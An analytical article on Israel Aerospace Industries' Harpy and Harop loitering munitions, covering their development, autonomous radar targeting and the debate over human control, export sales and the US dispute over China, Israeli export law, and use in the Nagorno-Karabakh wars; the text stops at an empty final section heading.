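# Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy and Harop in the Debate over Autonomous Weapons

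## How the Harpy finds and attacks a radar without an operator

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead that can wait over an area before diving on a target. It attacks the radars that anti-aircraft missile batteries depend on. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed it in the 1980s and still sells an updated version. A crew launches it towards a region where they expect enemy radars, and nobody approves the target after that. Many scholars and campaigners therefore describe the Harpy as an autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. IAI later built the similar-looking Harop, whose operator picks the target on video. Both weapons often come up in arguments about how much control people should keep over the use of force.

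The Israeli state owns all of IAI. The company's Systems, Missiles & Space Group makes the Harpy, and chief executive Guy Bar-Lev called that group the main driver of growth in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industry reaches record profits, despite Defense Ministry debt*. IAI has built uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft since the 1970s. In *History of UAV Development in IAI & Road Ahead*, Tsach, Chemla and colleagues trace their development from the Scout, which entered service in 1977, through the US Navy's Pioneer to the Searcher, Hunter and Heron. IAI reported sales of about $7.4 billion for 2025 and $6.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026, with 65% of sales going abroad. A share offering has been repeatedly delayed. In January 2026 an official told Al-Monitor (2026) that it could start in the second quarter, with an initial sale of 25–30%. In October the chairman, Boaz Levy,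 was "100% convinced" that a minority offering would come within a year and said that the state would keep control, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries IPO will launch within a year, says board chairman*. On 2 December parties negotiating a new government were still discussing a sale of up to 49%, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коалиция перемен обсуждает IPO "Авиационной промышленности" и "Рафаэля", чтобы погасить долги* (2026).

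### The radar that switches off

IAI built the Harpy to counter surface-to-air missiles such as the SA-2 and SA-6, which had restricted where the Israeli air force could fly in the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Such missiles had also brought down more than 200 US aircraft in Vietnam, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. A missile battery needs a radar to find aircraft and guide its shots, so its launchers are of little use if an attacker destroys the radar or frightens its crew into keeping it off. Air forces call this suppression of enemy air defences.

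The standard weapon against radars was a missile with an anti-radiation seeker, a sensor that detects radar emissions and steers the missile towards their source. Radar crews counter it by switching on for a few seconds, then off again before an approaching aircraft can locate them. StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) calls this one of the oldest tricks and still useful. If the radar is on a vehicle, the crew can then move it, so any position the attacker recorded is out of date.

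When an aircraft can circle overhead for hours, a radar crew takes a risk whenever it transmits, however briefly, but staying silent leaves the sky open to the attacker's bombers. Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* quotes Levy, who then ran IAI's missile group, describing targets that "'blink' for a few seconds at a time". He was speaking of a smaller and later weapon, but the Harpy uses the same idea.

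### Who designed it

IAI "was the first to invent this type of weapon", according to Naval News' *Loitering Munitions*, which is sponsored content promoting IAI's products. Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering weapons goes Naval (DefExpo 2020)* (2020) reports that the Israeli defence establishment encouraged research into uncrewed and autonomous weapons against missile sites after 1973, and that the Harpy followed as a concept in the mid-1980s. IAI first tested it in 1989. In *HARPY*, a brochure of October 2025, the company claims "over 40 Years of field operational experience", which would put the weapon in the field by 1985, four years before its first test.

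Other accounts partly credit foreign engineers. Kentron, a South African missile maker, reportedly sold IAI the design of its ARD-10 loitering drone in the late 1980s, and IAI developed the Harpy from it. Bayou Renaissance Man (2026), a personal blog, also reports a South African sale, and repeats a second story in which Israel bought the details of an anti-radar drone by the German firm Dornier after the German project ended, partly because of the Soviet collapse. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, so a later sale cannot explain the Harpy, which flew in 1989. Defense Update's *Loitering Weapons are making a Comeback* describes a German connection that fits the dates better. It reports that Israel and Germany had a joint "suicide drone" project in the early 1980s, which Germany dropped in favour of a reconnaissance aircraft and Israel is believed to have continued, leading to the Harpy.

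More than one of these stories could be true. IAI could have worked on the concept from the mid-1980s, learned from a German partner and still bought a South African airframe design to save time. But the evidence for each story is thin, and none is backed by a contract or a drawing.

Israel has a stronger claim to making this kind of weapon work than to inventing it. In the same decade, the American firm Northrop was developing Tacit Rainbow, a missile meant to fly a programmed course to the target area, loiter, listen for air-defence radars and dive on one. According to *Northrop AGM/BGM-136 Tacit Rainbow*, the programme was far over budget by 1987, mainly because of trouble with the seeker's software. The programme failed. iHLS's *The Story of Loitering Munitions* credits Israel with pioneering the weapon "by most accounts", which seems fair for a weapon that reached customers.

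The original Harpy is a small, slow aircraft. It is 2.7 metres long with a wingspan of 2.1 metres, weighs about 135 kilograms, and flies on a 38-horsepower rotary engine with a top speed of 185 km/h. Its warhead is commonly listed at 32 kilograms, though StrategyPage gives 23.

### An attack, step by step

People do their part of the targeting before launch, when they choose which signals the Harpy will treat as targets and load those parameters into it. Radar types differ in frequency and in the length and spacing of their pulses, so a receiver can tell them apart. Lawyers and diplomats call the loaded set of parameters a target profile. People make every decision at this stage, so a mistake in the profile is a human mistake, and the weapon will act on it.

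Next, a commander chooses the area to search and when to launch. The Harpy launches from a canister on a vehicle or a ship. Crews need a reason to think there are radars in the region, but IAI advertises that they can launch "without prior intelligence on the target's location". The launch is the last decision a person makes in the published attack sequence. IAI calls this "fire and forget".

The aircraft then flies itself to the loitering area. This kind of navigation raises little controversy, since a cruise missile also flies itself to a destination a person has set.

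Over the area, the Harpy flies a search pattern, at high altitude according to Vayu Aerospace, while its seeker searches for radar signals. It may circle for a long time without detecting any. If the enemy crew never transmits, the Harpy has no target, but the crew's missiles have no radar either, and the attacker's aircraft can pass in the meantime. The Harpy does not return, even if it finds no target.

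When a radar switches on, the seeker compares its signal with the loaded parameters. If they match, the Harpy attacks without contacting a ground station or waiting for approval. The debate about the weapon centres on this step. In *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, notes that the person launching the Harpy directs it at a general area and does not know which radars it will hit, only that they will fit the programmed parameters. Scharre later wrote in *Army of None* that "the Harpy itself chooses the specific radar it destroys" (quoted in Crichton, 2018, *In Army of None, a field guide to the coming world*).

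The Harpy then dives at the radar. IAI advertises a vertical strike, which it says maximises the weapon's lethality. Palladyne AI's *HARPY*, a sales page for the current model, lists shallow or steep dives from any direction. The warhead explodes at the radar, destroying the aircraft as well.

If the radar crew instead switch off while the Harpy is diving, its seeker loses the only signal it steers by. The weapon could continue towards the radar's last calculated position, or pull up and circle until the radar transmits again. Descriptions of the Harpy often assume the second, which would suit a weapon built to outlast crews who hide, but IAI's brochure does not settle the question. If the Harpy does resume its search, it also does so without an operator, and may then select a different radar from the one it first attacked.

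StrategyPage says an operator can use onboard cameras to steer the Harpy to a target that isn't emitting signals. This contradicts IAI's account of a fully autonomous, fire-and-forget weapon. StrategyPage's description closely matches the Harop, and the most likely explanation is a mix-up between the two.

### Four and a half minutes against two and a half hours

Aircraft fire the American High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) at the same kind of target as the Harpy. According to Brookings' discussion of Scharre's book, the HARM has about 4.5 minutes between launch and detonation and travels about 55 miles (roughly 90 kilometres), while the Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and cover more than 300 miles (480 kilometres).

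A rough check on the Harpy's figure takes one line. At its published top speed,

185 km/h × 2.5 h ≈ 460 km

of flight path, which is close to Scharre's number and slightly under it. This is the length of the track through the air and not a distance from the launcher, because most of the track goes in circles. The trip out also eats into it. If the loitering area lies 100 kilometres away, the Harpy spends about 32 minutes getting there and has some 360 kilometres of searching left. A real search would probably come out shorter still, since aircraft seldom loiter at top speed.

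On these numbers, the Harpy covers about five times the distance of a HARM but stays in the air 33 times as long, and the time matters more. Suppose a radar crew transmits for a few seconds once every hour, at an unpredictable moment. A HARM launched blind on a 4.5-minute flight has about a 7.5% chance of being in the air at that moment. A Harpy that circles for two hours will be there for at least one transmission. Nobody would launch a HARM blind, because its flight is so short that the pilot needs a particular radar to shoot at, and so a person has to choose one.

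Scharre argues that the Harpy and the HARM may have similar seekers and may not differ radically in their engineering, but the Harpy's long flight and wider field of view allow it to be used differently, which changes "the decision in the mind of the human operator". The operator has a particular radar in mind when firing a HARM, but only a region when launching a Harpy.

The newer version, the Harpy NG ("new generation"), increases this difference. Its seeker covers 0.8 to 18 gigahertz, where the old one covered 2 to 18, which adds the lower frequencies that many long-range search radars use. Vayu Aerospace also reports better location, identification and classification of targets. The NG shares its airframe with the Harop and can stay up for nine hours. IAI's brochure and product page don't give its speed, so the length of its search path can't be calculated from them. As an illustration,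 at the old model's 185 km/h it would fly about 1,665 kilometres in nine hours. A crew could launch the NG early in the morning, based on what they knew then, and it could select a radar in mid-afternoon.

### Autonomous, or only automated?

The US Defense Department counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon in much the same way, as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Under that definition, a person activates the weapon, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. The user does not choose the specific target or know exactly where or when it will strike.

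The Harpy, working as IAI describes it, meets both definitions. Scharre shows how narrow the distinction is by comparing the Harpy with the American sensor fuzed weapon, which scatters small munitions with infrared sensors over a group of tanks. Each munition fires at whatever hot vehicle it detects below. The pilot does not choose which munition hits which tank, but has seen the group of vehicles and judged it a proper target, so the weapon is only semi-autonomous under the US definition. If a pilot released the same weapon blindly over an area, Scharre adds, it would be selecting its own targets.

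Many engineers would object to calling the Harpy "autonomous". Scharre explains that people often use "automatic" for simple mechanical responses, such as a tripwire, and "automated" for more complex systems that follow rules. Some reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves in ways nobody could predict from reading their code. By these definitions the Harpy is automated, because it compares a signal with a stored description and dives if the two match.

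This describes the machinery accurately but does not answer the definitions, which depend on who selects the target and not on how intelligent the machine is. In a Harpy attack, no person selects the particular radar. Scharre argues that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless until one names the task. He compares a toaster with a mine, which both run on simple switches with no human in the loop, although only the mine kills people.

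A mine also "selects" its victim, yet Scharre notes that discussions of autonomous weapons generally leave mines out, partly because they are so simple and predictable. A defender of the Harpy could ask why a simple radar-matching circuit should not be exempt too. Scharre's other reason for the exemption is better, namely that a person puts the mine in a known place. Scharre does count the encapsulated torpedo mine, which releases a torpedo to chase a passing ship, as a weapon that selects its own targets. It needs no great intelligence to qualify, only the freedom to pursue a target. The Harpy has far more of that freedom, ranging over hundreds of kilometres.

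The Harpy's seeker also does not need machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, in which software derives its own rules from examples. It matches radar signals against a list, which is a much older kind of computing. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found references to AI technologies for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. They, too, treat the distinction between automated and autonomous as poorly defined and politically contested.

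The Harpy is widely considered an autonomous weapon because of what it can do, but Bode and Watts, citing the Red Cross, write that it remains unclear whether armed forces have ever fielded such systems in an autonomous mode. IAI advertises "unmatched mission success in combat" in its brochure but doesn't name a war, a date or a customer.

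## Sales, the dispute over China and the addition of an operator

IAI seldom names the countries that buy its loitering munitions, so researchers have had to reconstruct the sales from other sources. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) keeps the fullest public record. Its *Trade in and licensed production of major conventional weapons*, a register of Israeli deals with orders or deliveries between 1995 and 2005, lists four foreign buyers of the Harpy. They received 298 in total, though SIPRI marks every quantity except South Korea's as an estimate.

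| Weapon | Buyer | Dates | Number and price | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | South Korea | Order 1997, delivery 1998–2000 | 100 | Firm |
| Harpy | Turkey | Order 1999, delivery 2001–2004 | 108, probably $76 million | Sale firm, number estimated |
| Harpy | India | Order 1997, delivery 1999–2000 | 40 | Sale firm, number estimated |
| Harpy | China | Purchase 1994 or later, delivery by 1999 | 50, or about 100 for $55–70 million | Sale firm, number disputed |
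| Harpy | Chile | Unknown | Unknown | Doubtful |
| Harop | India | Announcement 2009, reported extra order 2019 | About $100 million, then 54 more | Sale firm, numbers from the press |
| Harop | Azerbaijan | By 2016 | Unknown | Firm |
| Harop | Netherlands | Announcement September 2024 | Unknown | Firm |
| Harop | Morocco | Unknown | Unknown | Uncertain |
| Harop | An Asian navy and another Asian customer | Announcement 2021 | Part of three contracts worth over $100 million | Sale firm, buyers unnamed |

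Some lists of Harpy users include Chile. SIPRI's register records a good deal of Israeli equipment going there, including radars, missiles and a second-hand missile boat, but no Harpy. The register doesn't cover sales completed before 1995, so an earlier Harpy sale is possible. *IAI Harpy*, an entry in an online weapons database, lists Azerbaijan and Morocco as Harpy customers. Other accounts link both countries with the Harop, so the entry may have confused the two weapons.

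The Dutch purchase is the best-documented Harop sale. The navy wants the weapon for two small support ships that will accompany its air-defence frigates, and plans to use it for fire support during amphibious landings, according to Defense News' *Dutch Navy to buy armed sidekick ships for its air defense frigates* (2024). The budget of €250 million to €1 billion also covers the ships, interceptor missiles and electronic-warfare equipment, so the Harop's price cannot be worked out from it. In a statement carried by SeaWaves, the defence ministry said that only IAI could meet its requirements quickly enough.

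Other buyers are harder to identify. In 2021 IAI announced the two Asian Harop sales along with a sale of a smaller munition, the Rotem, and gave one combined price. Defense Advancement's *IAI to Deliver Long Range Loitering Munitions* reports that two more countries later ordered long-range loitering munitions for $145 million. These could be the Harpy NG, the Harop or the Mini Harpy. *Israel's Rising Defence Exports Amidst Regional Conflicts* (Rajiv, 2026) reports that Israeli companies are making loitering munitions in Morocco, but does not name a model.

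Many sales may never have become public. In 2019, according to Janes, IAI's Levy said that the Harpy and Harop had sold "thousands of units in Israel and abroad". Israel's own purchases could account for many of these, but outsiders don't know how many.

### The sale to China

Accounts of the Chinese purchase differ on its date and size. In January 2005 Flight International dated it to 1994. *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (Shichor, 2005) says that negotiations took place in the mid-1990s and that about 100 Harpys were sold by 1999, for $55–70 million. SIPRI estimates that China ordered 50 around 1998 and received them by 1999. A deal struck in 1994 with deliveries at the end of the decade would roughly reconcile the dates, but the quantities would still differ.

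The price of $55–70 million fits a Chinese purchase of 100 Harpys better than one of 50. Turkey paid about $700,000 per Harpy, based on SIPRI's figures. China would have paid $550,000–700,000 each for 100, but at least $1.1 million each for 50. The comparison is rough, since such contracts often include launchers and training.

Israel told the United States about the sale. Shichor writes that Washington was unhappy but did not explicitly object. The Israeli journalist Alex Fishman wrote that officials in Israel took this to mean "everything is permitted", according to a UPI report carried by DefenceTalk.

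The United States then became less tolerant of Israeli arms sales to China because of a different system, the Phalcon airborne early-warning radar. Israel cancelled the Phalcon sale in July 2000 after Washington argued that it would shift the balance in the Taiwan Strait and could cost American lives. *Between Beijing and Washington* (Evron, 2013) describes implicit American threats to cut military aid. In 2002 Israel agreed to pay China $350 million in compensation.

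The Harpy sale became public in July 2002, when The Washington Times reported that several Harpys had appeared in a Chinese exercise in southern Fujian, opposite Taiwan. The Washington Times (2005) later dated the sighting to 2003 and the original sale to 2001. The 2003 date must be wrong, since the newspaper had reported the sighting in 2002, and the 2001 date conflicts with the other accounts.

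In January 2003, at the United States' request, Israel suspended all negotiations to export arms to China. Later that year it agreed to renew China's stock of Harpy spare parts and informed Washington. Shichor writes that Harpy components probably arrived in Israel in August 2004. By December, American officials had concluded that IAI was going to improve the weapons.

### Maintenance or upgrade?

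Israeli officials said Israel was servicing weapons it had already sold, with American knowledge. Such servicing is a normal part of an arms contract. Amos Yaron, the director general of the Defence Ministry, said Israel had supplied spare parts in 2002 but he had blocked delivery of seven more kits in 2004 because of American sensitivities. He said Israel had broken no American law or policy.

The Pentagon believed that Israel had misled it by describing better weapons as "spare parts". Flight Daily News reported that some officials also alleged that the work used technology the United States had shared with Israel. The original Harpy contained no American subsystems, so Washington could not object to the first sale on those grounds.

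An Israeli defence official told UPI that the contract with China covered both maintenance and upgrading, which weakened the claim that the work was only maintenance. If so, Israel and the United States disagreed mainly about whether the old contract still entitled Israel to do the work. Israel treated the upgrade as part of a deal that predated its promises to Washington, while the Americans regarded it as a new deal that Israel should have submitted for approval under the understandings reached after the Phalcon affair.

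American officials particularly feared sensors that could find a radar after its crew had switched it off. A weapon that had recorded the radar's last transmission could search the approximate area it came from, using an added camera to find the antenna or its vehicle. Switching off their radars would then no longer protect Taiwan's crews or American ships sent to help them. Shichor writes that IAI developed such sensors after the Chinese sale and put them in a newer model, reportedly sold to Taiwan. SIPRI's register lists no Harpy sale to Taiwan.

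IAI had been working in this direction since at least 2000, when Flight International reported that the company was developing a Harpy with both a radar seeker and an electro-optical sensor, a camera that shows the target. A separate, undated item in Flight International reported that China had ordered "a large number" of this version for $100 million. Such an order would have been far more significant than an upgrade, but neither SIPRI nor Shichor records one.

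### Joint projects suspended

The United States withheld technology to press its case, suspending work with the Israeli air force on the Joint Strike Fighter, which became the F-35, as well as projects on equipment for ground troops. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in June 2005 that Washington had also demanded details of more than 60 Israeli security deals with China, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales*. Evron adds that the Americans wanted senior Defence Ministry officials removed, above all the director general.

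On 16 August 2005 the two defence ministries announced a classified memorandum of understanding. Israel agreed to consult Washington closely on sensitive sales and to adopt parts of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary system of controls on conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses. The United States would gradually restore the joint projects as Israel carried out the terms. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying, "It doesn't create any veto power for the United States." Israel's ambassador, Daniel Ayalon, called mutual consultation the agreement's "major principle", according to *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* (2005).

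Evron describes something closer to a veto over China. Under the understandings, certain exports to China need American approval, and some deals have collapsed because approval took too long. The Pentagon's assurance may have been accurate for Israeli exports in general and still have left Israel little freedom over exports to China. Israel's defence trade with China ended in 2005.

It is still unclear what happened to the parts. Haaretz reported in June 2005 that Israel would keep them and expected to pay compensation, and the Arms Control Association wrote in August that the two sides were still negotiating the amount. According to the database entry *IAI Harpy*, however, Israel returned the munitions that year without upgrading them. The 2005 accounts are better evidence of what Israel intended, but they predate any final settlement. Either way, China probably kept most of its Harpys,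 since it had sent only some components to Israel.

### Who licenses a Harpy now

Until 2006 a unit of the Israeli Defence Ministry called SIBAT both promoted arms exports and licensed them. Other ministries did not always hear of a licence, let alone have the power to stop it. American officials blamed this arrangement for both the Phalcon and the Harpy disputes. That year the ministry moved licensing to a separate body, now called the Defense Export Control Agency. *Defense Export Control in 2007* (Eilam, 2007) traces the agency's creation directly to the rift over China. Promotion and licensing are now separate, but both remain within the Defence Ministry.

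Israel then passed an export control law in 2007, after more than two years of coordination with exporters, the United States and other allied governments, according to Port2Port's *Israel Passes New Export Control Law*. The Ministry of Defense's *Defense Export Control Law, 5766-2007* (2007) generally requires a company to have one licence to market a weapon and another to export it. Two Foreign Ministry employees sit on each committee that advises on marketing licences. If the ministries cannot agree, the dispute can go to a committee of ministers. Exporting without a licence carries up to three years in prison, or five in severe cases such as a sale to an enemy. DefenseMirror's *Israel Liberalizes 'Unclassified Weapons' Sales* reports that the government later let companies discuss unclassified weapons and quote prices without a marketing licence, though they still need approval before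 committing to a sale.

Autonomy is not a named criterion. Section 8 allows officials to refuse a licence because of the applicant's record, the type of equipment, the end user or the end use. They could treat the lack of an operator as a matter of equipment type. Section 7 also lets them set conditions on a weapon's technical characteristics, so they could in principle require a link to an operator. Israel does not publish its licensing decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ever done either.

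The published American complaints about the Harpy in 2005 concerned Taiwan, new sensors and shared technology, not the lack of an operator. The newer Harpy that IAI was developing would have given people more control over the choice of target.

### From a data link to a camera

The version reported in 2000 had a data link and a second sensor. IAI planned to launch a "squadron" of Harpys towards an area, where they would circle and receive updates about possible targets. People in a ground station or an aircraft would then set the order of attack. Without this coordination, several Harpys might all dive on the same radar and leave the next one untouched. The data link also meant that someone could choose a particular target after launch.

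Early descriptions of the Harop in Flight International's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD* include an electro-optical sensor and a satellite link, which let an operator select targets while the weapon circled. The Harop was 2.5 metres long with a 3-metre wingspan, carried a 23-kilogram warhead and could fly for six hours. In 2005 IAI and the European missile maker MBDA offered Britain a weapon derived from the Harpy. Defense Update reports that it reached the final round of a British competition, but Britain chose a domestic design. IAI showed the Harop publicly in 2009, before that year's Aero India air show.

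IAI's October 2025 brochure, *HAROP*, advertises nine hours of endurance and lists command posts, supply depots, tanks, air-defence systems and uncrewed boats as targets. The camera makes this longer list possible, because most of these targets emit no radar signal. They are also harder to identify. A radar whose signal matches a military one is very probably military, but a supply depot can look much like a civilian warehouse. The Harop therefore needs an operator more than the Harpy did.

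As IAI and the trade press describe the weapon, people can intervene at four points:

1. Before launch, the crew choose the area to search.
2. During the search, the operator watches the video and can select a fixed or moving target.
3. Before the dive, the operator approves the attack.
4. During the dive, the operator can still abort.

A Harpy crew can intervene only at the first of these.

### Why some analysts still call the Harop autonomous

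IAI's wording encourages the label. The brochure advertises both "autonomous platform operation" and "man-in-the-loop attack". The company says the Harop searches an area without prior intelligence, locates and identifies targets, plans its route and carries out the strike. The most natural reading is that the aircraft flies itself and a person decides on the attack, but the description doesn't specify how much of the identifying the software does. This matters because an operator who finds a tank in the video makes a different kind of decision from one who approves a tank the software has already marked.

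Bode and Watts accept that weapons like the Harop do not fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons, because a person rather than a sensor reading triggers the use of force. They are concerned about the quality of that person's decision, and argue that automation can make control over a specific attack "more nominal than meaningful" even when the operator has the final say. They also found too little public information to judge how good that control is in practice, and called on governments to disclose more, including how they train operators. The Harop as IAI sells it is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's and the Red Cross's definitions, but that classification is little guide to how carefully its operators choose.

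It is unclear whether a Harop can attack without approval. Some reference descriptions say it has a second mode, in which it homes in on radar emissions by itself as the Harpy does. IAI's current brochure lists only a camera seeker and mentions no such mode. IAI could build one without difficulty, since its Harpy NG has the same airframe and needs no approval to attack, but that does not show that any customer's Harop has it.

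IAI advertises the Harop as immune to satellite navigation jamming, but the operator's video and commands travel over a separate radio link, which an enemy can also try to jam. If that link failed, the Harop might keep circling, abandon the mission, or continue an attack the operator had already approved. IAI has not published which it would do. If a customer had set it to attack without the link, the Harop would be an autonomous weapon while the link was down.

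### The Mini Harpy and the smaller munitions

IAI announced the Mini Harpy, a 45-kilogram electric aircraft, in February 2019. According to Janes, it carries an 8-kilogram warhead, has a range of 100 kilometres and can fly for two hours. It combines the Harpy's radar seeker with the Harop's camera, so it can fly towards a radar that transmits only briefly and show the operator what is there, even if the crew have since switched the radar off. This is close to the capability that American officials feared in 2004 that China would get.

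IAI says the operator keeps control "up to the last moment" and can stop the attack at any stage, but it also describes the Mini Harpy as detecting a threat, locking on and attacking. It is unclear from the announcement whether the operator must approve an attack on a radar or can only stop one. If approval is required, a distracted operator or a broken link prevents the attack. Otherwise, the attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it in time, and IAI promises that the weapon will destroy its target "within seconds".

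IAI also makes smaller munitions that ground troops guide by camera. The Green Dragon, unveiled in 2016, is an electric aircraft that launches from a canister and carries a warhead of about 3 kilograms. The Rotem takes off and lands vertically, which Naval Technology's *IAI to sell HAROP system naval version to undisclosed Asian country* describes as a first for a tactical loitering munition. Three NATO countries ordered Rotems in 2023 for several million dollars, according to Shephard Media's *Israel Aerospace Industries signs two loitering munitions deals*.

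## The Harop in war and the spread of similar weapons

Azerbaijan was the first country known to use the Harop in combat, during four days of fighting with Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. Armenians had controlled the region, which is inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders, since the early 1990s. On 4 April, Karen Chilingaryan of Radio Free Europe's Armenian service filmed a drone diving behind the crest of a hill, according to Massis Post. *Kamikaze drone filmed in Nagorno-Karabakh conflict* (Peck, 2016) describes a loud explosion after the drone disappears and notes the Harop's distinctive shape.

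The video is good evidence that Azerbaijan used a Harop, but the hill hides whatever it hit. The Armenian Defence Ministry said that an Azerbaijani drone had struck a bus taking volunteers from Sisian, in southern Armenia, to the front. *At least 5 volunteers killed as Azeri drone hits Armenian bus* gives five dead, while ANCA's *Azeris Attack Bus Carrying Combat Volunteers, Killing 7* (2016) attributes seven deaths to a rocket fired from a drone, although a Harop carries no rockets. Garibov (2016), in *Karabakh*, reports a version in which the drone itself hit the bus and an eighth person died in hospital on 21 April. The deaths are hard to doubt, since the victims included the heads of two named villages. But only the ministry connects the filmed dive with the bus, and the video could show a different attack.

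The USC Institute of Armenian Studies (2017) counts more than half a dozen Harop attacks that month on Armenian forces and civilian infrastructure. It reports that three of them killed at least 11 people, including nine volunteers, and that ground fire brought down several Harops. An unconfirmed Azerbaijani account lists six accurate strikes against targets including a self-propelled gun, air-defence units, an assembly point for soldiers and a runway. Garibov's reference for that list is dated 20 February, six weeks before the fighting, so either the date is wrong or the list describes something else.

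A bus gives off no radar signal, so a seeker that homes in on radar could not have found it. If a Harop hit the bus on the road, an operator almost certainly picked it out on video, because a weapon sent to fixed coordinates would hit a moving vehicle only by luck. There is no public information about what the operator could see of the passengers.

It is also unclear who the operators were. The USC Institute says it is not known how far, if at all, IAI staff were involved. The question became more pressing in 2017, when two employees of another Israeli firm, Aeronautics, alleged that the company had punished them for refusing to fly an armed Orbiter 1K against Armenian troops as a live test. They said colleagues then carried out the attack and missed. Aeronautics denied wrongdoing, and Israel suspended the company's licence to sell the drone to Azerbaijan during an investigation.

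### Radars and biplanes in 2020

Azerbaijan went to war again on 27 September 2020 and recovered much of the territory in 44 days. Bode and Watts estimate from SIPRI's figures that it had 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, another small Israeli loitering munition. With so many types in use, observers struggled to attribute individual strikes. The research group Oryx catalogued destroyed Armenian equipment from photographs and video, but did not identify which loitering munition hit what.

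The Harop's best-documented target is a 36D6 "Tin Shield" radar, which finds aircraft for S-300 missile batteries. A video posted in October 2020 appears to show a Harop destroying it. CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* reports that loitering munitions attacked S-300 units early in the war. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, claimed the destruction of seven S-300 launchers, two guidance stations and one radar.

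Azerbaijan's running totals were inconsistent, which is a reason to treat such claims carefully. Hecht (2022) found in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* that officials had claimed 61 air-defence targets of all kinds by 7 October and cut the figure to 27 two days later. Aliyev's final count was 73.

Azerbaijan reportedly fitted old Soviet An-2 biplanes with remote controls and flew them into range of Armenian missiles as bait. When Armenian crews tracked the biplanes by radar, they gave away their own positions, and Harops attacked. According to Hecht, Armenia's older long-range systems were designed for targets bigger and faster than drones and in effect could not detect them. The An-2 is slow, but it is a full-sized aircraft that the crews could track, which helps explain why the tactic could have worked.

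Accounts differ over how the Harops found the radars. The analyst Joël Postma, whom Bode and Watts quote, writes that the Harop picked up the radar signal and dived on it. EVN Report also describes the weapon as targeting radars autonomously, with manual targeting as an alternative. IAI sells the Harop as a weapon with a camera and an operator. If Postma is right, Azerbaijan's Harops worked like Harpys and no person chose which radar to hit. But another sensor could have located the transmission and an operator could then have found the antenna on video, and footage of the dive would look the same in either case. Bode and Watts think the Harop may be able to strike without human assessment, although its users currently keep an operator in the loop.

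An attack on a Tor, one of Armenia's few modern short-range missile vehicles, provides better evidence of human choice. Hecht writes that the Azerbaijanis watched it from a safe distance until it folded its antenna and drove into a garage, then hit it with several loitering munitions. A radar seeker can't follow a vehicle whose radar is off, so people must have selected this target. Hecht doesn't identify the munitions.

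Armenia also tried jamming, and CSIS reports that Russian-supplied equipment disrupted Azerbaijani drone operations for four days. An Armenian general later confirmed some success but did not say whether the jamming brought drones down, so these accounts do not establish what a Harop does when it loses contact with its operator.

### Did drones decide the war?

European Security & Defence (2021) calls the Second Nagorno-Karabakh War the first modern war "primarily decided by unmanned weapons", crediting the Harop and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, a reusable drone that fires small guided munitions. Small Wars Journal attributes nearly all the battle damage to unmanned aircraft. *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Rubin, 2020) describes how drones destroyed Armenia's air defences and then its tanks, artillery and supply trucks, until it had to accept a humiliating ceasefire. The NATO Defense College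 adds that Azerbaijan took little ground until the second week, but that Armenia's early losses had by then set up its defeat. TB2s overhead made it dangerous to send reinforcements or supplies.

Hecht compared such accounts with the pictures. Oryx's images cover nearly 60% of the equipment that Aliyev said Azerbaijan had destroyed, and drones account for about 75% of the losses in them:

0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45

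Drones therefore destroyed at least about 45% of the claimed total. The true share could be higher, since drones probably also hit many unphotographed trucks far behind the front. But applying the 75% to the whole war would be wrong. Unlike artillery shells, drones film their own successes, so a collection of pictures tends to exaggerate what drones did.

The 563 certain drone kills average about 13 a day. Azerbaijan's first ground attacks failed, and it lost at least 2,900 soldiers, compared with almost 4,000 Armenian dead and missing. Those losses are inconsistent with the army simply advancing after drones had cleared the way.

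Armenia's air defences were also weak. Most were obsolete Soviet systems, and the TB2 flew too high for them, according to CSIS. Hecht counts only six Tors, which the Armenians sent out singly instead of having them cover one another. Calcara and Gilli (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, stress that Azerbaijan had superior forces to begin with, as well as Turkish surveillance and electronic warfare, special forces behind Armenian lines and mercenaries on the ground. Even Rubin suspects that electronic warfare had blinded the Armenian radars and allowed the drones to operate. Kofman (2020) calls the drones' role more an evolution in air power than a revolution, since aircraft have long devastated ground forces with poor air defences.

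According to Calcara and Gilli's study of Libya, better-prepared crews shot down several Turkish drones in May 2020 by switching off their radars and aiming with cameras. The same tactic would leave a Harpy without a target, but not a Harop.

The evidence that the Harop was decisive is weaker than the evidence that drones in general were. Azerbaijan had used Israeli loitering munitions since 2016 without a breakthrough. After a four-day clash in July 2020, an Armenian general claimed to have destroyed more than a dozen of them. Hecht writes that the only change between that clash and the war was the arrival of the TB2. Until then, the Armenians may have been fairly good at shooting down loitering munitions, or Azerbaijan may have been holding its own in reserve. Hecht concludes that the drones were essential to the victory but did not win the war alone, and this conclusion fits the figures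 best. The Harop probably contributed most by attacking air defences in the first days, which made the skies safer for the TB2.

### Israel's own strikes

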